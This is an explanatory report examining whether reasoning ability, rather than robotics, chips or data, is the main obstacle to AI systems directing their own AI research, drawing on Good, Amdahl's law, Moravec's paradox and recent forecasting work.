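# Is advanced cognition the main obstacle to AI that can direct its own research?

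## What does it mean to say that cognition is the bottleneck?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that improves AI systems. People still direct this work, with considerable help from the systems themselves. The leading AI companies want to build systems that can also direct it, by deciding what to investigate, carrying out the investigation and acting on the result with little or no human guidance. A common view is that the main obstacle is today's systems' weakness in advanced cognition, meaning the mental abilities that research requires: reasoning, planning, learning, judging evidence and forming new ideas. On this view, sensory-motor skill, the ability to perceive the physical world and act in it with a body or a robot, matters little.

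An older version of the claim came from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that faster chips alone would not solve it. The Institute was contrasting software with computing power and did not discuss bodies. So a person who calls cognition the bottleneck may be denying that robots matter or that chips do, and evidence about robots will not settle whether chips matter.

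### How people improve an AI model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers, first to make the model good at predicting text and later to make it good at tasks such as writing working code. A full-size training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers try most ideas on smaller models first.

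OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own research routine. Researchers design a possible improvement, write tests that measure the model's performance, and build the software to try the improvement at scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and successful ideas go into the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

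The research institute Epoch AI has made the most detailed list of what this work consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. It sorts more than sixty research tasks into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. OpenAI now uses the same six to classify what its own coding agents do. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and the web.)

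The idea of sparse attention can be followed through all six. Language models contain a mechanism called attention, which lets them use the earlier words in a text when processing each word. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. Sparse attention reduces that computation by using only some of the earlier words.

In the Decide phase, researchers judge whether developing an attention mechanism that uses less compute is worth a month of a team's time and a share of the chips, or whether better training data would bring more. In the Design phase, they turn that choice into something they can test. They work out which other words the model can draw on when it processes each word, how large the trial model should be, and what comparison would show a real gain. In the Build phase, they produce the code and datasets. The Run phase covers training and testing, and Epoch AI also includes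 monitoring runs for problems, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the service to users stable.

In the next phase, Analyze, researchers work out what the results mean. If the sparse version scores worse than the original, the idea may be bad or the code may have a bug. One researcher interviewed in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) worried that when an agent runs an experiment and reports failure, it is unclear whether the method or the agent is at fault. In the last phase, Communicate, researchers pass findings, feedback and decisions on to other people, who start the next round of deciding.

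Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close human direction; at 5, it does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the writers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. They also concede a deeper limit, since future systems might improve in ways that look nothing like present human research. For example, a system might never need to write a memo summarising its results if it could pass them to its copies some other way.

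In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) instead divide the work into four stages (ideas, experimental design, running experiments and analysis) and put coding and data collection under design. They count safety and security research as AI R&D, along with work on making models more capable. They also expect the human role to change as AI does more of the work, perhaps towards checking that experiments were sound.

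### Implementation and research taste

Much of the argument about cognition depends on the distinction between implementation and research taste. Implementation is writing code, debugging and running experiments that someone has already specified. Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Of the six phases, Build and Run roughly correspond to implementation, and Decide, Design and Analyze to taste. The match is loose, since Chan and colleagues point out that watching over a large training run takes rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, which sounds a lot like judgement.

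Software engineering is cognitive work. Debugging a program that gives subtly wrong numbers, for example, takes hard thinking. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. Once AI systems can do that engineering, a large part of the cognitive obstacle is gone. The claim that cognition is *still* the bottleneck is therefore a narrower one, mostly about research taste and keeping a long project on course when nobody has written down what success looks like.

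OpenAI's milestones illustrate the difference between carrying out research and directing it. In September 2026 the company reported that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. Such a system can be very useful and still need someone to decide what is worth researching. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

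### Good's argument

People care about AI that can direct its own research because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The classic statement comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, excerpted on organism.earth) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

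The claim that cognition is the bottleneck amounts to a defence of the second step in Good's argument, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good asserts this without arguing for it. If he is right, thinking is enough, and a machine with no body could start the process. If improving machines also takes physical work, huge numbers of chips, or data that someone must go out and collect, then a machine that surpasses people intellectually could produce a good design but perhaps do no more.

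His definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could begin the loop just as well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, put the critical milestone at systems that can do the work of today's AI researchers. For their interviews they used an even looser definition, under which a system counts if it contributes meaningfully to the development of frontier models. They contrast this with an earlier, stricter definition, under which the system must be able to replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. The word "remote" excludes any job that a person cannot do through a screen.

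Good had no doubt that an explosion would follow, but many people since have doubted it. Field and colleagues cite François Chollet, an AI researcher, among critics who expect diminishing returns or other basic constraints to prevent one. In Ball's version of the sceptical case, if ten times more computing power raises a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, the next tenfold increase raises it only to 99.9%. Optimists answer that there are still plenty of better methods to find. Ball cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that human researchers at a single company already get roughly four times more out of the same computing power each year. This disagreement is about what happens *after* AI can direct research, not what it would take to get there.

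### Two questions in one word

The word "bottleneck" conflates two questions. The first is what must still be achieved before AI can direct its own research, which this report calls the obstacle. The second is what would set the pace of research once AI could do so, which it calls the limiting input. This is whichever input to research, among thinking, computing power and data, would speed progress most if there were a little more of it.

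Cognition can be the main obstacle to AI that directs its own research without being the limiting input to research once that AI exists. Suppose today's systems lack research taste, and this is the only thing stopping a company from handing its research over to them. Cognition is then the obstacle. If somebody trains a system that has taste, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, around the clock, and good research ideas become plentiful. The chips needed to test those ideas may well remain scarce, in which case computing power becomes the limiting input.

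The reverse is also possible, though less likely. Systems might already think well enough but be held up because they lack some kind of data that only people can gather. Once people had gathered it, progress might depend mainly on how much careful thinking the company could pay for.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a formal model. It divides research into tasks that only humans can do and tasks that AI can also do. A system's capability determines what share of tasks only humans can do, while its efficiency determines how much research work it does per unit of computing power. A tenfold gain in efficiency would therefore not reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do.

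Permission is also a separate matter from ability. OpenAI reports that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. A company might keep that arrangement out of caution long after its systems could work without it, so the arrangement is weak evidence of what the systems lack.

### What a slow step does to a fast process

Amdahl's law, the usual tool for reasoning about pace, comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that joining many processors together would not be enough to make computers fast. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads went on managing data, and that this work seemed to have to happen in sequence. Clever design might halve that share but probably could not cut it by two-thirds. This overhead alone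 would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors did the rest.

The paper contains no formula, but later engineers wrote one down. Let *p* be the share of total time that goes on the part being improved, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole is the old time divided by the new:

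speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the whole program would run at most four times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on implementation, and AI makes implementation 20 times faster. Those 60 days become 3, but the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 43 days and is 2.3 times faster overall. Even if implementation took no time, the project would still take 40 days, which limits the speed-up to 2.5 times.

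| | Implementation | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Implementation 20 times faster | 3 days | 40 days | 43 days | 2.3 |
| Implementation 40 times faster | 1.5 days | 40 days | 41.5 days | 2.4 |
| Implementation 20 times faster, everything else twice as fast | 3 days | 20 days | 23 days | 4.3 |

Before the AI arrived, doubling the speed of implementation would have saved 30 days, and doubling the speed of everything else would have saved 20. Afterwards, speeding up implementation would save only a day and a half, while speeding up everything else would still save 20 days. The other work takes as long as it did before, but it is now nearly all of the project. OpenAI similarly expects that as automation continues inside the company, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take a larger share of researchers' effort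 and become the important bottlenecks.

The 60% is an illustration taken from Owen's interviews with eight researchers, one of whom guessed that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments, such as the swap to sparse attention, would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that the same ability would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If it saved 5 days in 100, even perfect automation of this work would speed research up by at most about 5%. The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on *p*, and researchers who do different work will give very different values for it.

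The formula also gives the same result whatever fills the other 40 days. Thinking has become the limiting input if researchers spend those days choosing experiments and puzzling over results, but computing power has if they spend them waiting for training runs to finish. This is one reason to be wary when someone offers Amdahl's law as proof that either one is the bottleneck.

It also assumes that people will keep working in the same way, which they probably won't. A contributor to the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* holds that the slowest step can still limit a complex process, but that excellent choices of experiment can make up for some slowness in coding and running them. A team that needs three experiments instead of ten waits less, even if each run takes just as long. If implementation is quick and easy, the team can also take a cruder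 approach, building and testing twenty versions of an idea and spending less time working out which is best. The ceiling of 2.5 holds only for a fixed list of tasks, so a team that changes the list can exceed it.

### The rival candidates

Three other things might be the bottleneck in one sense or the other.

Bodily skill would be an obstacle if improving AI required physical work that people could not keep doing for the system. Finding such a step in any of the six phases would be evidence that bodily skill is an obstacle, while a system that took a research project from question to result using only a keyboard and a network connection would be evidence against this.

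Computing power would be the limiting input if good ideas went untested for lack of chips. It would be evidence for this if research sped up when a laboratory added chips but barely sped up when it added researchers, human or artificial. It would be evidence against it if two researchers with the same chips made very different amounts of progress. Computing power is harder to separate from cognition as an *obstacle*, because larger training runs are one of the main ways to make models think better. Someone can consistently believe that AI lacks research taste and that more chips would produce it.

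Data would be the bottleneck if models stopped improving for lack of examples to learn from, even with good research plans and spare computing power. It would seem much less of a bottleneck if AI systems could produce the examples themselves. Chan and colleagues note that such synthetic data already plays a growing part in AI R&D.

Coordination may belong with these three, at least as a limit on pace. An Epoch AI essay on parallel research argues that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing up the work and combining the results. A million artificial researchers who duplicate one another's experiments would accomplish far less than they could if their work were well divided.

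Cognition is the bottleneck if an AI system working on an open question still picks poor experiments or misreads their results when it has working code, ample chips and all the data it asks for. If it chooses and interprets experiments as well as an expert, but a laboratory still cannot leave it to run the research, the obstacle is something other than cognition.

Real difficulties will not always divide neatly into cognitive and non-cognitive ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model, two difficulties that benchmarks tend to leave out. Managing ambiguous goals takes judgement. The wait is partly due to limited chips and the time that runs take, but a researcher who can predict from a small, early result how a large run will turn out has less waiting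 to do.

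## Is abstract thinking harder for machines than seeing and moving?

Since the 1970s, many roboticists have held that reasoning is fairly easy to build into a machine, while seeing, walking and handling objects are very hard. Even if they are right, cognition could still be the main obstacle to AI that directs its own research, because a hard skill is an obstacle only if the work requires it. But some went further and argued that a machine cannot learn to think well until it can sense and act. If that were true, building an artificial researcher would first require solving a good deal of robotics.

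### Turing's two routes

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory published in 1968, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered building a machine with a body and one without. The first approach was to replace a man part by part with machinery, using television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". The computer serving as his brain would be too big to carry, so it would control the body from a distance. Turing remarked that even then the creature would have no contact with food, sex or sport. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, recounts that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but set it aside as too slow and impractical.

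He preferred to see what people could do with a "brain" with more or less no body. He suggested five tasks for it: playing games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics. Brooks points out that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI research in its first decade.

Turing started with thinking because the technology of 1948 could not produce the robot. He did not claim that thinking was the harder or more important half. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive item on his list, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

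### Moravec's paradox

By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the results came as a shock. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. When he wrote, his colleagues had just built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level. He thought a robot that could find and move the pieces would still be complicated and unreliable.

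People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Its best-known statement is in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec also compared the nerve circuits of the human retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job, and estimated that matching a retina would take a billion calculations per second. Scaling this up, he estimated ten trillion for the whole brain. On this basis he judged that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

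In Moravec's comparison, common sense is hard for machines, as seeing and moving are. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contained no information about what a bicycle was. The reasoning Moravec called easy used small amounts of clean information that people had prepared in advance, which is very different from deciding what a confusing experiment means.

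This also explains why Moravec expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did. They would have the competence of reptiles by about 2010, learn like mammals in the 2010s, simulate their surroundings like monkeys in the 2020s, and reason like people only in the 2030s. Separate reasoning programs would keep improving, but camera images were too noisy and bulky for them to use until a robot's simulator could supply tidy facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. So Moravec expected a broadly capable reasoner to come last, even though he thought reasoning was easy to mechanise. In an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published, he called it a giant mistake to seek full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Robots were also behind his earlier forecast. In the preface to a book he was writing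 that year, Moravec (1998) admitted that the household helpers he had projected in *Mind Children* did not exist.

Moravec's paradox is doubtful as a general rule. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, described something very like it as a myth in 1983. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that nobody has tested it. A proper test would plot how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. AI researchers find most of these boring or hopeless, so they work on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Looking only at those tasks makes it seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

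That is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast which tasks machines will do next. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's specific comparison, because the chess programs did play well and the robot arms did drop the blocks.

### The argument from evolution

The paradox has lasted partly because it came with an explanation. Moravec and Brooks each gave a version, and their shared argument goes roughly like this:

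1. Evolution spent far longer on perception and movement than on abstract reasoning.
2. The longer evolution works on a skill, the more refined the machinery behind it becomes.
3. Engineers find refined machinery hard to reproduce and crude machinery easy.
4. So once a machine can perceive and move, reasoning will be a fairly small addition.

Brooks (1990) noted in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form about 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded from these dates that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

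Moravec had earlier made a related argument by comparing species in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). He observed that plants and animals fixed in one place never developed complex nervous systems, while intelligence appeared separately in several kinds of animal that move, such as mammals, birds and octopuses. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, tries several approaches, then grips the bowl with some arms and the cork with another, and pulls. An animal that moves about meets more kinds of situation, so it gains more from general methods. Moravec concluded only that mobility may be one route to machine intelligence.

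The dates are accurate enough for this argument, even if some have shifted since 1990, but it is less clear what they measure. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that older knowledge. If so, the relevant age is that of the older knowledge, which is hundreds of millions of years, and the argument would give no reason to think reasoning is simple.

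A skill's age also does not fully explain how refined it is. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) points out that basic communication is very old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that evolution refines a skill only if the skill is old and has made a large difference to survival and reproduction for most of that time. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication does not, because it was of little use to an animal whose neighbours were bad at it, and the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new.

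He also argues that the human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. The brain has around 100 trillion of them, which at one byte each comes to 100 terabytes. The genome holds, by his figures, about 400 megabytes, or 250,000 times less. It can specify only a general layout, a way of learning and some instincts, and each child has to learn the rest. On this view, half a billion years of evolution produced a very good *method* for learning to see and move. Engineers could find an equally good method, or make up for a worse one with much more data and computing power.

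That possibility undermines the inference that a skill must be hard to engineer because evolution spent a long time refining it. Evolution refined eyesight for a long time, and computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, programs that learn from examples suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and that progress was delayed partly because no one had yet used graphics chips.

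A short evolutionary history is an equally poor guide to what is easy. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that any observer will find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however unlikely it was, because planets without intelligent life have no observers. They were answering the argument that engineers can build intelligence because blind evolution produced it, but Brooks's argument has the same weakness. Suppose a million planets have animals as clever as chimpanzees, and only one of them ever has scientists. Those scientists will find that they descended from apes, and may well conclude that apes normally evolve into people. The speed of the change is still some evidence that the step was easy, since a freak event need not have happened so soon, but it is much weaker evidence than the dates alone suggest.

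Moravec's octopus example weakens his case further. In slides on the same problem, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent after descending from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. That level of intelligence therefore looks relatively easy to evolve, unless the ancestor's nervous system was itself a lucky start. But the repeated evolution of clever animals doesn't show whether human intelligence is also easy to evolve or is a hard step up from the crow and the octopus. If it is a hard step, research-level thinking is difficult.

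Brooks's remaining conclusion is that reasoning is a small addition to a machine that can already move around. He considered the objection that evolution may have sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case engineers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. This was fair evidence about mobile robots, but it did not show how his robots would come to do mathematics.

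In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh saw no reason to think that wandering about and avoiding obstacles would lead to higher thought. He granted that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its perception is well tuned to its tasks. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, relies mostly on a trained eye. But a creature with the concept *red* can recognise that apples and paint may both be red, and can consider whether something else might be. Adding more reflexes does not obviously produce that ability. Researchers use it constantly, for example when they wonder whether a method failed because the trial model was too small.

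### Does thinking need a body?

The embodiment thesis holds that reasoning depends on having a body. It goes further than the claim that reasoning is easier to build than seeing and moving, which would let engineers build reasoning first and leave robots for later. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the body was indispensable to reason, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he criticised a tradition from Plato to Descartes that treats the body as an obstacle to it.

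Brooks turned a view of this kind into an engineering programme. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count. His reason was that no single description of the world suits every purpose. A program that describes a scene as boxes, bananas and heights can plan how a monkey might reach the fruit, but it can't use that description to decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks thought it better for a system to keep looking at the world than to store a description of it.

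His first robot, Allen, could move around a room without a map or a plan. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger when the object was closer, and moved in the direction of the total push. It would sit in the middle of the room until someone approached, then scurry off without hitting anything.

Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a foundation for AI. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", a software robot that worked inside Unix. It had to plan with incomplete information and carry out part of a plan before it could work out the rest. Experiments were also cheaper, and nobody had to spend months on cameras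 and motors. The agents that now write and run code for AI laboratories are much more like Etzioni's softbot than like Allen.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known current defender of a milder view. He argues that text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that machines will not reach human-level intelligence until they learn to predict that world from video and other sensory data. He thinks a machine could learn much of this by watching, so in his view it needs perception more than a body.

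Language models are the main evidence against the strict thesis. Developers trained them mostly on text, with images added later, and they became fluent in many languages, which Turing thought depended too much on senses and movement. They have since solved hard mathematical problems, including some that had been open for decades. Brooks's hypothesis, read literally, should have ruled this out. Some kinds of advanced thinking may still need a body, but anyone defending the thesis now has to specify which.

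The usual defense of the thesis is that models get their grounding secondhand, from text by people with bodies who have experienced heavy boxes and rotten bananas. This seems right, and it is close to what Turing called "cultural search", the idea that people learn mainly from the other people around them. Brooks took that idea as a reason to build sociable robots, but a model trained on an enormous library is also learning from a culture, in a way. Secondhand grounding may be enough for an artificial researcher, because the machine does not have to repeat the sensing if people have already done it and written down what they found.

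LeCun's version is harder to test. Recent models have learned from images as well as text, so their success does not show that thought is possible without perception. It also does not show that other people's experience will be enough to answer questions nobody has written about, which are common in research. In AI R&D, though, the missing experience is mostly of how models behave when trained differently, and an agent can get that by running programs.

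### Why expert reasoning came before housework

In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models to control robots, notes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that the language models still could not write down an answer with a pencil. The company's own robots were then succeeding about half the time on chores such as using a key or turning a sock inside out. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, judged that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity.

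This order is the reverse of Moravec's timetable, but it fits his paradox well. It also fits Erdil's December 2024 forecast that AI would take over the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, before it took over the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He based this partly on how much people differ in their abilities. A brilliant mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Erdil takes wide variation in a skill as a sign that evolution never optimised it very hard, and therefore that machines will probably match people at it sooner.

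Physical Intelligence offers a simpler explanation for the order, which is how much data was available. People have put vast amounts of reasoning on the web. Nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. For most of the chores, the company trained its robots with less than nine hours of new examples per chore, starting from a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks. A comparison model without that earlier robot training completed none of the chores. If data is the main reason, reasoning came first largely because people happened to write so much of it down.

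Hardware and the consequences of failure may matter too. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, while two recent robot hands have 17 and 94 touch sensors. A language model can fail at a mathematics problem thousands of times for very little money. A robot has to make each attempt in real time, and it may break something when it fails. But poor hands explain less of the difficulty than one might expect. Benjie Holson, the engineer who devised the household challenges, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. The robots he saw at Physical Intelligence had no force sensors.

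For machines, the line between easy and hard sometimes falls between predictable and variable tasks rather than between thinking and moving. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reports that humanoid robots can do backflips but still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. A backflip is hard for people, but a robot can perform nearly the same one every time, whereas staircases and glasses vary. Narayanan finds a similar pattern in reasoning, where programs did well at chess, which has fixed rules, but went wrong in messier settings. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) recommends judging how hard a task is for AI by considering several factors together, including how much of the brain's resources it uses, how much training data exists, and how difficult it is to check whether an attempt succeeded.

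Research-level thinking is still difficult for machines. They reached expert reasoning before they could do housework, which ranks the two by difficulty but doesn't show how difficult either is. Progress from the theorem provers of 1965 to olympiad gold took about sixty years and a lot of computing power and data. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of thirty. He writes that leading AI systems already use more computing power than the brain and much more data, yet were still worse at many things in 2024.

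An olympiad problem also comes with much of a researcher's work already done, because someone has chosen it, stated it exactly and made sure that it has an answer. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". That now looks too pessimistic about mathematics. But he suggested that one cause was a lack of verifiers, which are quick and accurate ways to tell a good answer from a bad one. Mathematics has better verifiers than any other science, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. There is no such check for a decision to spend a month of a team's time on sparse attention.

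Erdil saw a similar gap for research in general. He thought the only obstacle to automating the abstract reasoning in research was a shortage of good data, which companies could probably overcome by paying people to produce examples and having AI systems generate more. That is plausible for skills where someone can tell which examples are good, but less clear for research taste, because experts often disagree about which experiment was worth running and may not find out for months.

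## Does improving an AI system require physical skill?

Housework is still harder for machines than olympiad mathematics, but a lack of physical skill delays AI that can direct its own research only if the research requires that skill. Very little of it does. Researchers at AI laboratories work at computers, and the physical work that AI depends on mostly happens in chip factories, power stations and data centres.

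### What researchers do with their hands

A team testing sparse attention reads papers, argues, writes plans and code, starts the training run, and then studies graphs, scores and samples of the model's writing. This work requires no physical skill beyond typing, and an agent that can issue commands directly does not need to type.

Improving an AI system sometimes requires looking and listening. Someone working on a speech model has to judge whether its voice sounds natural, and someone working on a video model has to notice when a dropped cup falls too slowly. An AI doing this work would need fairly advanced perception, but it wouldn't need a camera, microphone or arm, because the audio and video are already files on a computer.

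Of the six phases, Run involves the most physical work, because Epoch AI includes the upkeep of large computing clusters in it. Much of that upkeep is also done remotely, since software can detect a failing chip and move its work elsewhere, but a technician eventually has to replace the part in person. Laboratories that build models for robots also need people to guide robot arms through tasks and record the movements, but improving a language model doesn't require such recordings.

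The pandemic provided rough evidence that AI researchers can work far from the machines. Office staff at many technology companies worked from home for much of 2020 and 2021, and AI progress did not visibly slow. OpenAI released its coding model Codex in August 2021, for example. Technicians still went to the data centres and engineers to the chip factories, so this evidence applies only to researchers.

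### Why forecasters talk about remote workers

Several forecasters define the AI they are trying to predict by what a person can do over the internet. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this early on in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her examples of such AI was a "virtual professional", a program that can do roughly what an educated person could do with a computer and an internet connection.

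In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that she had been imagining a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, particularly scientific research. She now thought that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could help build the rest. If the field were ten years of work away from producing an artificial scientist, AI developers that made progress ten times as fast would get there in one. On this view, the speed-up can begin before anyone solves laboratory robotics.

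She also expected AI development to be easier to automate than most sciences, partly because it leaves more for a model to learn from. She suggested that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is in some sense visible in the code, while much of the thinking and experimenting behind a biology result never reaches the published paper.

The strict "any remote R&D worker" definition, which Field and colleagues chose not to use in their interviews, comes from the researcher Daniel Eth. It requires no physical skill but very advanced cognition, since "any" includes the people who set a laboratory's research direction. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate, Cotra, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) disagreed widely about dates but used a similar target, the point when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote.

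Remote work is a convenient target because employers already know what a remote worker can do. It also makes up a far larger share of AI research than of most other work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that a person could do only about 34% of them from home with a computer and an internet connection. A system that could do only remote work could therefore do nearly all of a researcher's job, even though it couldn't do most of the tasks in the economy.

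*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, also does not require physical skill for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The paper proposes a scale for progress towards AGI and treats physical skill as something that makes a system more general. It notes that machines' physical abilities lagged behind their other abilities, and it leaves open whether a system might need a body to learn some kinds of thinking. A later report from the same company, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), leaves robotics out of its forecasts, although it says that AI's means of acting on the world will matter greatly.

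Holden Karnofsky, also then at Open Philanthropy, set a broader target in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He called it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or many specialised ones working together. He did not restrict PASTA to remote work, and much of science requires physical tasks. But when he imagined training such a system as if it were playing a game, the moves he listed were all desk work, such as downloading papers, adding notes to a file and writing instructions for new experiments.

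Two months later, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a gap. If AI could propose experiments but not run them, the small part of the work it could not do might hold back the rest. The gap is a serious problem for PASTA in chemistry or medicine, but it is unusually small in AI research, because a system that thinks of an experiment on a language model can usually start it itself.

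### Chips, buildings and electricity

A typed command can start an experiment only because other people have made the chips, put them in a building and supplied it with power. People mine quartz, refine it into silicon and etch circuits into the silicon at chip factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, owns most of the most advanced factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems.

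In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three ways AI could feed back into its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, a company uses them to train a better system, and that system looks for still better methods. In the chip-design loop, AI systems improve chip technology, so the same money buys more computing power for AI systems working on the next improvement. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and the robots they control make more chips, which run more AI systems.

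| Loop | Physical work involved | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Almost none while existing chips keep running | Days to months |
| Chip design | Making and testing prototypes, changing production lines | Months to a few years |
| Chip production | Building fabs, their machinery, data centres and power supplies | Years |

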